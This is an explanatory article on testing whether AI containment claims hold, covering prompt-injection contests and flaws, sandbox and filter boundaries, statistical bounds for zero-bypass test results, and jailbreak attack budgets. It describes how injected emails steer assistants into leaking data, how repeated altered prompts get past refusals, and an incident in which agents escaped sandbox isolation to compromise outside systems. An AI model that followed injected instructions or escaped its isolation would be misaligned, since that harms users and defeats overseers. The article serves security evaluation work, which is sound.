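# Testing claims that an AI system is contained

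## What a containment claim says and how to make it testable

AI containment is the practice of limiting what an AI system can do or reveal, even when someone is trying to get past the limits. These limits include a virtual machine without an internet connection, a list of permitted actions, a filter on the text going in and out, and training that makes a model refuse certain requests. Companies that build and sell AI systems test such limits and publish the results, usually in a sentence or two, with claims such as "nobody broke out of the sandbox," "the filter blocked every attack," or "customer data cannot leave."

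These sentences look alike, but each would need quite different evidence, and some are worded so that no evidence could disprove them. Computer security researchers have worked on this problem for about fifty years. Their usual method is to word the claim so that an attacker could prove it wrong, then have an attacker try to get past the limit. The wording comes first because even a thorough attack can't show whether a vague claim is true.

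Here, a boundary is anything its builders intend as a limit on an AI system. A containment claim is a statement that a named boundary stops named events, with or without conditions.

### One example and the basic terms

Suppose an office assistant built on a language model reads its user's mail, answers questions about it and can send messages. One email in the mailbox contains a profit forecast that must stay inside the company. Strangers can also email the user, and the assistant reads those messages too.

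*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest with cash prizes built around such an assistant. In the last of its four levels, a simulated user asked about the second-quarter budget, and contestants tried to make the assistant send out the forecast figure. They could act only by putting an email in the mailbox. This technique is called prompt injection. Someone plants text in material that a model will read, and the model follows it as if its user had written it. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, explains that a system is open to this kind of theft when it combines private data, text from an attacker, and a way to send data out. Microsoft 365 Copilot, a commercial assistant, had all three when Aim Labs reported a flaw in it in January 2025. INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute, lists that flaw in its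 vulnerability register with a severity of 9.3 out of 10 (*CVE-2025-32711*, 2025).

In the example, the boundary is everything that stands between a hostile email and an outgoing forecast. A bypass is an event that the boundary should have prevented and did not. If the forecast gets out, the bypass is also leakage, which means that protected information crossed the boundary, whether through the assistant's send function or through a route not meant to carry information. A stranger's email that makes the assistant delete the mailbox is a bypass without leakage. The attacker is whoever or whatever searches for a bypass. It may be a contestant, a program that writes thousands of emails or, in other settings, the contained AI itself.

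The threat model sets out what the attacker knows, what it can access and how much effort it can use. In the contest, the organisers told everyone how the defences worked and what counted as success, and they gave feedback on every attempt. They withheld the assistant's standing instructions, the exact name of its send function and what the assistant wrote. The limit on effort is the search budget, which may be set in attempts, computing, time or expert hours. The attack success rate is the share of targets on which the attacker succeeds within that budget. An attacker who extracts the forecast from 3 mailboxes in 10, sending up to 100 emails to each, has a success rate of 30% at a budget of 100 emails, but might have a rate of zero at a budget of one.

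### Kinds of boundary

A learned boundary is behaviour that a model acquired in training. Examples are the assistant's tendency not to follow strangers' instructions and a separate model's flagging of suspicious mail. Abdelnabi and colleagues deployed several such boundaries, including a commercial classifier and a language model acting as judge. How a learned boundary responds depends on the wording of its input, which the attacker chooses.

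A programmed boundary is ordinary code that decides what the agent may do. It can be a permission rule, such as one that allows mail only to addresses inside the company, or a system that tracks data. A tracking system labels the forecast confidential, applies the same label to whatever the assistant derives from it, and blocks any outgoing message with that label. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) treats such designs as reference monitors, an old term for components that check every action against a policy before it happens. Its examples include Progent, which applies explicit rules to each tool call, and FIDES, which tracks labels. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, Nvidia and several universities, explains a known weakness of tracking. Once a model has mixed text from several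 sources, the only safe assumption is that its output carries all their labels, so before long everything is labeled confidential.

An isolating boundary puts the whole system in a closed compartment. A container separates programs that share one operating system, while a virtual machine gives the system its own operating system on simulated hardware. Isolation suits an agent that writes and runs code. It does little to contain the email assistant, whose job is to send mail, because from outside the compartment a message that includes the forecast looks like any other.

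Other writers classify defences differently. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), for example, sorts them by whether they act on the text, the model or the execution of actions. Products can combine several kinds of defence. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a model assess each action and also uses permission rules and an optional sandbox.

Programmed and isolating boundaries depend on trusted parts, which are components that a guarantee assumes work correctly but does not check. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* includes the host operating system, the isolation mechanism, the policy and the monitor among them. The paper also discusses a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents got past their isolation through a service that the sandboxes shared and compromised systems at the AI company Hugging Face. The agents were in internal training and evaluation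 with some safeguards off, and no outside attacker was directing them.

The difficulty is much older than language models. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer could run somebody else's program on private data and be sure that it passed nothing back to its owner. Forbidding the program all contact with other programs would be enough, but Lampson thought this rule quite impractical. Some contact therefore has to remain, through a supervisor program that the customer trusts, and every contact is a possible channel for leaks, including a file, the bill for the service, and even the load that the program puts on the machine. Whoever writes the supervisor must list all the channels and block each one. Lampson doubted that anyone would find a rigorous way to identify them all in a system of even moderate complexity, and suggested capping the flow through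 the obscure ones as an easier alternative. The email assistant has the same problem, except that the suspect is now anyone who can get text in front of the program, rather than the program's owner.

Readers of a test result need to know what kind of boundary was tested, because two defences can both record zero successful attacks for different reasons. *The Same Zero* (Yin, 2026) tested two defences against 12 attack variants in 30 malicious scenarios. One required a confirmation on the platform's own record before any risky action and checked the action's details in code. The other combined a warning in the model's instructions with a keyword filter. Neither let an attack through. With the first defence, the model went along with the planted text about half the time, and the code stopped it. With the second, the result depended largely on the model failing to produce a complete harmful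 action, and it completed none of the 20 harmless tasks either. On a harder benchmark, the warning and filter let through 6.2% of attacks, or one of 16 cases. That is weak evidence, and Yin's seven-round attempt to break the warning on its own failed, so the expectation that learned refusal will fail first remains mostly a prediction.

### Three claims behind one phrase

*Software Assurance Using Structured Assurance Case Models* defines a claim as a statement about a system that people can evaluate as true or false and can support with arguments from objective evidence. "Zero bypasses", as a sentence about the email assistant, could stand for any of these:

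- None found: testers looked for a way to make the assistant send the forecast and recorded no success.
- A rate: attacker A, with budget B, succeeds on less than a share p of targets.
- Impossible: as long as assumptions S hold, nobody can make the assistant send the forecast.

A none-found claim reports only what past testing found. The test log supports it, and only a mistake in the log can refute it; a bypass found later leaves it true. Anthropic made a careful none-found claim in the September 2026 system card (a published safety report) for its model Claude Fable 5.1. The company named its outside testers and reported their effort, which matters because such a claim can be true even after very little testing. One firm, Trajectory Labs, spent roughly 74 hours and over 6,500 requests and obtained no working exploit (attack program) from the model alone. The company added that it does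 not expect its filters to be "perfectly robust".

A rate claim covers trials that nobody has run as well as those in the log. Testing it takes enough trials of the right kind, and even then a clean result (a test in which the testers recorded no bypass) only supports an upper confidence bound on the rate, calculated from the number of trials. One bypass does not refute the claim that a rate is below 1%, but ten in a hundred independent trials would, for any practical purpose. The rate depends on A and B. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. By fitting the attack to the defence, they achieved success rates above 90% against most of them. The original figures may well have been accurate for the attackers used in the original tests.

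An impossibility claim covers every email that anyone could write. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^400 strings of 100 words, while the whole LLMail-Inject contest drew 461,640 submissions, so any feasible number of failed attempts leaves nearly all cases untested. A single email that gets the forecast out while S hold proves the claim false. Böhme (2024), in *SoK*, compares "this system is secure" with "all swans are white", which one black swan refutes but no number of white swans can confirm. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, formalizes this asymmetry: observation can show that a system is insecure but never that it is secure. Support for an impossibility claim has to come from an argument, ideally a proof, that leads from S to the conclusion, together with evidence that S are true of the system in use. Failed attacks help modestly, as a check for mistakes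 in the argument or the evidence.

The condition "while S hold" needs watching. Böhme cites seL4, an operating-system kernel for which researchers proved that information moves through storage only as the security policy allows. Five years later, Spectre, a leak through the underlying processor, violated the proven property. The proof covered the program but treated the processor as trusted. Cryptographers had met the same problem earlier. The US standards agency NIST's 1999 *Status Report on the First Round of the Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard* discussed DFC, a candidate cipher whose designers offered "provable" security against some attacks under a certain mathematical model. Other researchers had by then attacked reduced versions of DFC using methods the model didn't cover.

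In such cases a defender can fairly reply that the theorem still holds, even though the user's secret has leaked. The assumptions S therefore have to be written down before the test, each in a form that somebody could check, because a defender who lists them afterwards can always find one that failed.

Critics of a boundary can make equally untestable claims. Herley points out that no number of uneventful years can refute the prediction "this will fail" if it has no date. He had used a six-letter password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident.

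### Turning "zero bypasses" into a statement that can fail

A containment claim should first specify the event it forbids, because the number of failures depends on that choice. In the LLMail-Inject data, about 29,000 distinct emails made the assistant call its send function correctly, and only about 3,000 of those also escaped the detectors. Forbidding any such call therefore gives roughly ten times as many failures as forbidding only undetected ones. Either is a reasonable thing to forbid. The result for Claude Fable 5.1 depends on a similar choice. In four of the Trajectory Labs sessions, an exploit eventually emerged, but a second, weaker model supplied the decisive steps, so it doesn't count as an exploit "from the model alone".

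The system version in a containment claim has to specify the setting and safeguards as well as the model. According to the news site VentureBeat, Anthropic's February 2026 figures for Claude Opus 4.6 show no successful injection in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface, the breach rate by the 200th attempt was 57.1% with safeguards and 78.6% without them. A claim that named only the model could have used any of these numbers. The claim also has to state the number of attempts, because the rate on the graphical interface without safeguards was 17.8% after a single attempt.

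Nasr and colleagues sort attackers by their knowledge and access. Some can inspect and compute with all of the model's internals, some see the scores the model gives to possible outputs, and some see only the final text. If attackers who see only text never succeed, that is weak evidence that an attacker with the model's full parameters would also fail.

An attack's success rate depends on what counts as one trial. The contest had 839 participants, 461,640 submissions, 208,095 distinct texts and 64 combinations of task, model and defence, and any of these could serve as the denominator. Suppose that 32 submissions succeed, each against a different combination. That is 0.007% of the submissions and half of the combinations.

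A grader, which may be a person, a fixed rule or another model, then has to decide whether an attempt succeeded. The contest used a rule that required a call to the send function with the right address and the forecast figure in a set form. Such a rule is easy to apply consistently, but read strictly, it would miss an email that gave the figure in other words. Human review has weaknesses too. Trajectory Labs reported 11 candidate breaks of Claude Fable 5.1, and by Anthropic's account, a review of the transcripts traced all 11 to requests that its policy allows. Another reviewer or another policy might have counted some of them as breaks.

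With all this fixed, a developer might claim the following about the email assistant. In 400 trials of version 2.3 with the mail filter and the recipient rule switched on, no message containing the forecast figure, in digits or in words, went to an address outside the company. Each trial paired one mailbox with one hired tester, who had read the filter's documentation, saw the assistant's replies and could send up to 50 emails. A program searched all outgoing mail for the figure, and a person read whatever the program could not parse. The developer expects testers of this kind to succeed on fewer than 2% of new mailboxes.

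That claim is long, but an opponent can check every part of it. The count is wrong if the log contains an outgoing message that the program missed, and forty successes on the next 400 mailboxes would refute the prediction. A tester who succeeds with 5,000 emails would refute neither, but a customer worried about such an attack can see that the developer has not tested for it.

### When two success rates are comparable

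Researchers and vendors also use success rates to rank things: this filter let through 2%, that one 9%. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that the evidence often does not support such rankings. On their account an observed rate is an estimate of some underlying probability, much as the survival rate in a clinical trial is an estimate of how patients in general will fare. They give two conditions that together make a comparison meaningful. The underlying probabilities must be ones that it makes sense to compare, which they call conceptual coherence, and each observed rate must be a sound measurement of its own probability, which they call measurement validity. To define the probability at all, a tester has to fix the criteria for success, the population of goals from which the test cases come, and the conditions under which the attacker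 works. (They call this whole package a threat model, which is wider than the usual sense of the term.)

Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a published comparison of two ways to make Llama 2, an open model from Meta, answer harmful requests. Generation Exploitation, which varies the settings that govern how the model picks its words, scored 0.89. Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which optimises a string to add to the request, scored 0.31. But Generation Exploitation generated 392 answers to each request, 8 under each of 49 settings, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the grader. Greedy Coordinate Gradient generated only one answer per request. If a request has a 1% chance of producing a harmful answer each time, the chance of at least one in 392 independent tries is 1 − 0.99^392, or about 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival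 under one treatment with three-year survival under another.

They also tested repetition by itself, sending plain harmful requests, with no attack method, to a smaller Llama 2 model 50 times each at a high randomness setting. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. In another study, the best of 17 attack methods scored 88% on that model. The graders differed, so the two figures are not exactly comparable, but the best method's advantage over repetition looks small. A vendor making a containment claim has the opposite temptation, to allow each attacker fewer tries, because that lowers the success rate.

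Even when two systems are given identical tests, grader errors can distort the comparison. Let α be the true success rate, t the share of real successes that the grader recognises, and f the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The expected observed rate is then tα + f(1 − α). Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems with the same true rate, 0.5, and a grader that is right 80% of the time on both. Its errors lean towards false alarms on one system and towards misses on the other, so the expected observed rates are 0.60 and 0.46. They recommend measuring the grader's accuracy separately for each system. When a test records no successes, the main concern is that t may be low. If a grader never raises a false alarm but recognises only one bypass in ten, a true rate of 5% gives an expected observed rate of 0.5%, and a test of 100 independent trials will record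 zero successes more often than not.

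## Working out what zero bypasses in n attempts supports

The developer of the email assistant reported 400 trials without a bypass and expected testers to succeed on fewer than 2% of new mailboxes. A short calculation can check whether 400 clean trials support that prediction, but deciding what to count as a trial is much harder. Surgeons can use the same calculation to estimate the risk of a complication they have not yet seen.

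### The bound

Let p be the chance that a single attempt gets past the boundary. If p is the same for every attempt, and the outcome of one attempt has no bearing on the others, then n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. By convention, statisticians rule out every value of p that would make a clean result less than 5% likely. The largest value left is the 95% upper bound, which solves

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

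Since ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small, the bound is roughly 3/n. Hanley and Lippman-Hand presented this "rule of three" to doctors in their 1983 paper *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons reading reports of zero complications, when n is above 30.

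For the email assistant, the bound is 3/400, or 0.75%, which is well below the developer's 2%. A thousand clean attempts give a bound of 0.3%. That still allows up to 3,000 bypasses in a million attempts of the same kind, and an attacker with a script can make a million attempts.

*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains that the 95% means that if the true rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%. It doesn't mean that the rate is below the bound with 95% probability, which would depend on how plausible the various rates were before the test. The bound also isn't an estimate of the rate, because much lower rates can produce the same result. A perfect boundary always gets through 1,000 attempts without a failure, and one that fails on average once in 2,000 attempts does so about 61% of the time.

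Testers should exclude from n any attempt that timed out or crashed the test equipment, because it provides no evidence about the boundary. *PACE* (2026), a paper on a permission system for AI agents, reports such technical failures as a separate rate and drops a result from its main table if that rate exceeds 5%.

Adding several bounds overstates the risk. Suppose ten filters each guard one route out of the mailbox, and each has stopped all 1,000 attempts against it. Adding their 0.3% bounds gives 3% for an attacker who tries every route once. But if every filter were as bad as its bound allows, ten clean tests would almost never occur. Taken together, the tests bound the sum at about 0.3%. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* lists this compounded pessimism among the shortcomings of the rule of three.

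### Attempts that repeat one another

Testers often write a few dozen attacks and produce the rest by changing the wording, the language or the target, so the attacks are rarely all independent. If a filter catches one variant because of something they all share, it will catch the others too, and testing them adds no evidence. For example, if 1,000 attempts come from 20 families of 50 variants, and each family succeeds or fails as a block, the test has only 20 trials. With zero bypasses, the 95% upper bound on the bypass rate is then 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or 13.9%.

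Most cases are less extreme. The intra-cluster correlation, ρ, measures how alike the outcomes within a family are, from 0 (no more alike than outcomes from different families) to 1 (always identical). With m attempts per family, the effective number of trials is n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ). *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions generated from each underlying rule. The correlation averaged 0.896 across 30 models, so the whole benchmark was equivalent to about 130 independent questions. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of flattery in Google's Gemini models, ρ was only 0.171, but because the same 350 prompts recurred in every condition, 8,830 responses were equivalent to about 1,716 independent ones. Neither dataset consists of attacks, but testers who generate attack variants from templates should expect a similar effect.

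Adding variants to a family soon stops helping, because the effective number of trials per family can never exceed 1/ρ. If ρ is 0.1, a family of attacks counts for at most ten trials, even if it contains a million variants. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) gives the same limit for asking a model to judge one item repeatedly. In that paper, ten judgments were equivalent to 1.1 independent ones for the most correlated model and 1.8 for the least correlated.

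Testers estimate ρ from how successes cluster, so they can't estimate it from a test with no successes. Another common remedy is to resample whole groups of related attempts, as *PACE* does when attacks share a task, but if every attempt failed, every resample will contain only zeros. Testers have to estimate ρ from other data, such as the same attacks run with the filter switched off. This gives only a guess at ρ for the filtered system, but a better one than assuming ρ is zero.

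Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, also warns against treating the effective number of attempts as a real count. A beta-binomial model, which gives each family its own success rate, is more principled. For 1,000 attempts with no bypasses, in 20 families with ρ = 0.1, the effective number is about 170, which gives an upper bound of 1.75%, while the beta-binomial model gives roughly 0.9%. The simple 0.3% bound, which assumes the attempts are independent, is far too low in either case.

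### Attackers who choose their attempts

Even with a thousand independent attempts, the bound covers only further attempts drawn in the same way, and an attacker can choose attempts differently. *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* describes a hypothetical program that accepts a kilobyte of input, which allows about 10^2,400 possible inputs, of which 10^100 make it misbehave. Testing a billion random inputs per second wouldn't find one of these before the end of the universe, but somebody who understands the program might. A bound from random testing would be correct, but it wouldn't limit that person's chance of success.

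A defender who finds many bugs can still miss the one an attacker finds. In *Why Information Security is Hard*, Anderson supposes that a defender has ten million hours of testing a year and finds 100,000 bugs, while an attacker finds one. There is only a 10% chance that the defender has found the attacker's bug.

Kaur argues more generally that a clean result on one distribution of inputs puts no upper limit on the failure rate under another, unless somebody justifies an assumption that links them. The link to ordinary use looks weak for AdvBench and HarmBench, two public lists of harmful requests. Their prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled 9,089 real user queries. Real attacks might be closer to the lists, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of them to compare.

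The developer's 400 trials partly avoid this problem, because hired testers ran them and were free to adapt to the filter. The bound therefore applies to testers of that kind. But if only eight people ran the trials, at 50 mailboxes each, and each person stuck to a few methods, the effective number of trials could be close to eight and the bound close to 31%.

### Fifty programs and one hidden file

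*Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (Sargsyan, 2025) reports a sandbox test in which both problems appear. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as an automated researcher, had to write analysis programs without seeing the validation data, which a trusted program would later use to score them. Sargsyan told the model exactly where the file containing that data was. An adversarial version of the instructions rewarded only accuracy on the validation data and told the model to load any such data it could find. Each program ran twice, once with the data folder intact and once in a Linux compartment whose file system didn't contain the file. A tracer recorded every successful opening of the file, including by any process the program launched.

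Without isolation, all 49 usable programs written under the adversarial instructions for a private dataset read the file (a fiftieth didn't compile), as did all 50 programs for a public dataset. None of them did inside the compartment. For 50 clean runs, the upper bound on the leak rate is 5.8%, or 6% by the rule of three.

That 6% is an upper bound on how often this model, with these instructions, would write a program that gets the file despite the isolation. It doesn't measure how hard the compartment is to break. In every run, the model tried to open the file at the path it knew. Linux handles that request the same way every time, so as a test of the compartment, the 50 runs are close to a single attempt repeated 50 times, and the upper bound for one attempt is 95%. Sargsyan reports no attacks on the operating system's own isolation mechanism, which would be a different kind of attempt.

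The case for the boundary rests mostly on its design, since a program can't open a file that is missing from its view of the disk. The leak rate of 1.00 without isolation also matters because it shows that the attempts were real and that the tracer could register a leak. But Sargsyan tested the compartment as a separate component, and the released system doesn't yet use it.

### How far a clean result should move belief

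Someone deciding whether to deploy a system may care less about the worst rate still possible than about how much safer the system looks after the test. Kaur works this out for tests of whether a model produces harmful output, where the boundary is the model's trained refusal. The calculation compares an unsafe system, which fails at rate p, with an acceptable one, which fails at a lower rate r × p. In most of the examples r is 0.5. A clean result in n independent trials has the likelihood ratio

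Λ = [(1 − p) / (1 − r × p)]^n.

The odds that the system is unsafe after the test are the odds before it multiplied by Λ, so the test is worthless if Λ is 1. For a test of 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, Λ is 0.07 if unsafe means failing 1% of the time. Someone who began at 50:50 should then end with about a 7% probability that the system is unsafe. If unsafe means failing 0.1% of the time, Λ is 0.77, and the same person should end at 44%.

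Kaur calls the largest factor by which one result could move the odds, within a fixed testing budget, the evidential ceiling. In the direction of safety a clean result is the best that can happen, so its ratio sets the ceiling, and no later rescoring or aggregation of the same outcomes can raise it. To shrink the odds to a fraction τ of their former value, a tester needs

n ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − p) / (1 − r × p)], or about −ln τ / (p(1 − r)).

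With r = 0.5, that comes to these numbers of clean, independent trials:

| Rate that counts as unsafe | To halve the odds | To cut them tenfold | To cut them a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

The choice of τ depends on the stakes. A regulator who starts at even odds and thinks releasing an unsafe system is a hundred times as bad as a needless delay needs the hundredfold column. The zero-failure bound is the special case of the same formula in which the acceptable system never fails. Then r is 0 and Λ is (1 − p)^n, so 299 clean trials bring Λ below 0.05 when p is 1%.

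The formula also implies that, with at most N trials, a clean result can't reach τ for any failure rate below about −ln τ / (N(1 − r)). Kaur takes 100,000 trials as the feasible limit, at which point a clean result can't even halve the odds for failures rarer than about 1.4 in 100,000. For rates below that, Kaur advises developers to stop enlarging the benchmark and look for other kinds of evidence. Ten million independent trials would lower this threshold a hundredfold. Automation makes that many attempts more practical, but it doesn't make them independent. A stricter grader can also help, because the relevant rate is the rate of whatever the grader counts.

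Kaur also compares a clean result with a test that records exactly one failure. The two carry equal evidence when the unsafe failure rate p is about ln(1/r) / (2n(1 − r)), which is 0.13% for 520 prompts and r = 0.5. At lower rates, the single failure is stronger evidence. At 0.001%, it nearly doubles the odds that the system is unsafe, while a clean result barely changes them. At higher rates, the clean result is stronger, and Kaur reports that at 1% it carries 1.4 times the evidence of one failure. At 1%, an unsafe system would fail about five times in 520 prompts and an acceptable one between two and three times, so a single failure also favours the acceptable system.

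### Better attacks instead of more attempts

A tester can also get more evidence from each trial. Let q1 be the chance that a test procedure finds a failure in an unsafe system, and q0 the chance that it finds one in an acceptable system. One clean run multiplies the odds that the system is unsafe by (1 − q1)/(1 − q0). In an illustration by Kaur, one clean run of a procedure with q1 = 0.9 and q0 = 0.1 cuts these odds ninefold, which would take about 4,400 clean prompts from a fixed list that triggers failures 0.1% of the time in an unsafe system and 0.05% of the time in an acceptable one. If q1 and q0 are both 0.9, a clean run provides no evidence. If they are 0.9 and 0.85, five clean runs provide slightly less evidence than one clean run with 0.9 and 0.1. A high success rate against unsafe systems is therefore a poor reason to choose an attack unless the rate is much lower against acceptable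 ones.

These values are invented, and real ones are hard to get. Estimating q1 requires a system known to be unsafe, such as one with a planted bypass, and Kaur finds that developers almost never report the result. Estimating q0 is generally even harder because it requires a system known to be acceptable. But when the claim is that no bypass exists at all, q0 is the rate of false alarms, and how strongly zero bypasses supports the claim depends almost entirely on q1.

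A run here means a whole campaign. An expert who sends a hundred probes, choosing each based on the last, has completed one trial, and an independent repeat has to start afresh with another operator or random seed. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse the method in their own favour by counting the probes separately. Trajectory Labs sent 6,500 requests to Claude Fable 5.1. If each had been an independent trial and none had produced a bypass, the bound would be 0.05%, but it would be 26% if the requests amounted to only ten independent campaigns.

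### Eight test suites measured against these limits

Kaur applied the formulas to eight public test suites, using only each suite's prompt count and assumed failure rates. Seven of the eight have the 299 prompts needed to make a clean result less than 5% likely when the true failure rate is 1%. None has enough prompts to do the same at 0.1%. A model with that failure rate would get a clean result on AdvBench 59% of the time, on StrongREJECT (313 prompts) 73% of the time, and on the largest suite, a 2,100-question subset of SafetyBench, 12% of the time.

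Comparing two models takes more prompts. If one fails on 1% of prompts and the other on 0.5%, the chance of detecting the difference ranges from 15% with the smallest suite to 59% with the largest. An 80% chance would require about 3,700 prompts per model. Kaur's audit is about size, and Kaur acknowledges that the suites measure different things. XSTest, the smallest, contributes 250 harmless requests that test whether models refuse too much, and SafetyBench is multiple choice. The calculations also treat prompts as independent, which overstates the evidence from every suite that contains variants of the same prompt.

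Published results often omit the counts needed for even this simple calculation. In nine public reports from leading developers, Kaur found just one harm rate with exact counts of both failures and trials. Counts can also be reported per prompt rather than per answer, as in Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2. Four of 328 prompts drew a response that graders judged more harmful than a standard refusal, which gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the rate per prompt. But the model answered each prompt five times, and the card doesn't include how many of those answers were judged more harmful, so readers can't calculate the rate per answer, which is what users would experience.

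### The older limit from life-critical software

Aviation engineers faced the same arithmetic much earlier, with far stricter targets. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Its mean time to failure is about 10^10 hours, so engineers would expect to wait 1.14 million years for the first failure if they tested one copy, or 114 years if they tested 10,000 at once. Fixing bugs during testing doesn't make this practical. For one program, the fitted trend implied that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs, and that finding the last would take 340,000 years.

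Butler and Finelli allow an exception for slow systems that engineers can test quickly. If a system handles one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait drops to 1.3 years. Many AI boundaries look more like this than like flight control, because a tester can send the email assistant more hostile mail in an afternoon than it would otherwise receive in years. It is then harder to make the attempts varied enough than to run enough of them.

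Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how long a clean record should be expected to last. For an observer who starts with no view about the failure rate, a system with t0 failure-free hours has a t0/(t0 + t) chance of surviving another t hours, which is one half when t equals t0. Similarly, if every value of the bypass probability p is equally plausible at the start, the chance of no bypass in the next m attempts after n clean ones is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After 1,000 clean attempts, the chance of at least one bypass is therefore about even in the next 1,000 attempts of the same kind and 91% in the next 10,000.

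Littlewood and Strigini concede that such an ignorant observer is rather unrealistic. Real engineers know something about the design, and when the count is zero, that knowledge greatly affects what they can conclude. Suppose someone gives a boundary a 50% chance of being perfect. If they think an imperfect boundary is equally likely to have any failure rate, 1,000 clean attempts raise the 50% to 99.9%. If they think an imperfect boundary would fail once in 10,000 attempts on average, the same test raises it only to 52%. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, advise analysts to state what they know, because supposedly neutral starting points can lead to conflicting advice and deliberately cautious bounds can backfire in later decisions.

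Conservative Bayesian inference is a compromise for assessors who know something about the bypass rate but can't justify a full set of prior probabilities. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* describes a method in which the assessor states one defensible belief and then assumes the most pessimistic set of probabilities consistent with it. Suppose the assessor is 80% confident that the bypass rate is below one in 10,000, and wants to be 95% confident that it is below one in 1,000. This takes about 1,730 attempts with no bypasses, compared with 2,995 for the plain bound. Starting from 90% confidence, it takes about 830. The assessor has to justify the initial 80% or 90% with evidence from outside the test.

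For very strict targets, nearly all the confidence has to come from evidence other than the test itself. Littlewood and Strigini consider a system that must run for a median of a million hours before failing, and that has run for a thousand hours without failure. In their example, an observer who concludes that the system meets the target must have believed, before the test began, that it had a 46% chance of surviving a million hours. A good record with similar products gives only limited confidence. If a development method has succeeded ten times out of ten, an observer who started with no view of the method should still expect a one in twelve chance that it fails next time.

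In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini noted that fast computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, and that the main doubt was now whether the test equipment and the grader could be trusted. They also denied the common claim that they had set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can support. One solution they had discussed in 1993 was to design the surrounding system so that the software didn't need an extreme reliability figure. For example, guidelines for Britain's nuclear industry barred anyone from assuming that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so separate safety mechanisms had to provide the rest of the required reliability.

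## Setting the attacker's search budget

An attacker needs only one success, so a boundary that stops 99.9% of attempts can still be easy to get past. If each attempt has an independent 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 63% in 1,000 attempts (1 − 0.999^1000) and over 99% in 5,000.

Real success rates seldom climb this fast, because some targets are harder than others. Suppose 10% of hostile emails succeed against one mailbox in a hundred, and none succeed against the other 99. The average chance per email is still 0.1%, but after 1,000 emails to each mailbox the attacker has broken only 1% of them, and sending more won't help. For a given average chance per attempt, any variation between targets lowers the success rate of an attacker who tries repeatedly.

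Tests on real agents show the effect. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025) comes from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the US AI Safety Institute. Its staff used prompt injection to give an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet five malicious tasks, which ranged from sending a stranger a harmless email to stealing the user's files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57% with one attempt and 80% with 25. If every attempt had had an independent 57% chance, ten would have been enough to break practically everything, so some cases must have been much harder than others. (Repetition wasn't the biggest factor in these tests. On one set of tasks, attacks developed for this particular model raised the success rate from 11% to 81%.)

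The graphical-interface figures for Claude Opus 4.6 that VentureBeat reported show the same pattern. The attack success rate was 17.8% at one attempt. If all targets had been equally hard, it would have passed 99% by the 25th attempt, but without safeguards it was only 78.6% at the 200th. Some published results omit attempt counts. The summary of Anthropic's June 2026 system card says that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, but without an attempt count, readers can't tell whether that lead would hold over more attempts.

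### A power law and its derivation

The first widely used forecast came from work on jailbreaking, getting a model to answer requests it was trained to refuse. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) made small random changes to the text of each of 159 harmful requests and resubmitted it until the model complied or they had tried 10,000 versions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 0.6% of the requests when each was submitted once, unaltered, with 41% after 100 altered versions and with 78% after 10,000.

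The negative log of the success rate fell roughly as a power of the number of attempts N, following aN^(−b). For text attacks, a curve fitted to the first 1,000 attempts predicted the success rate at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. The predictions were consistently too low for the models that ended up with the higher success rates. The relationship was empirical, with no explanation of why b took the values it did.

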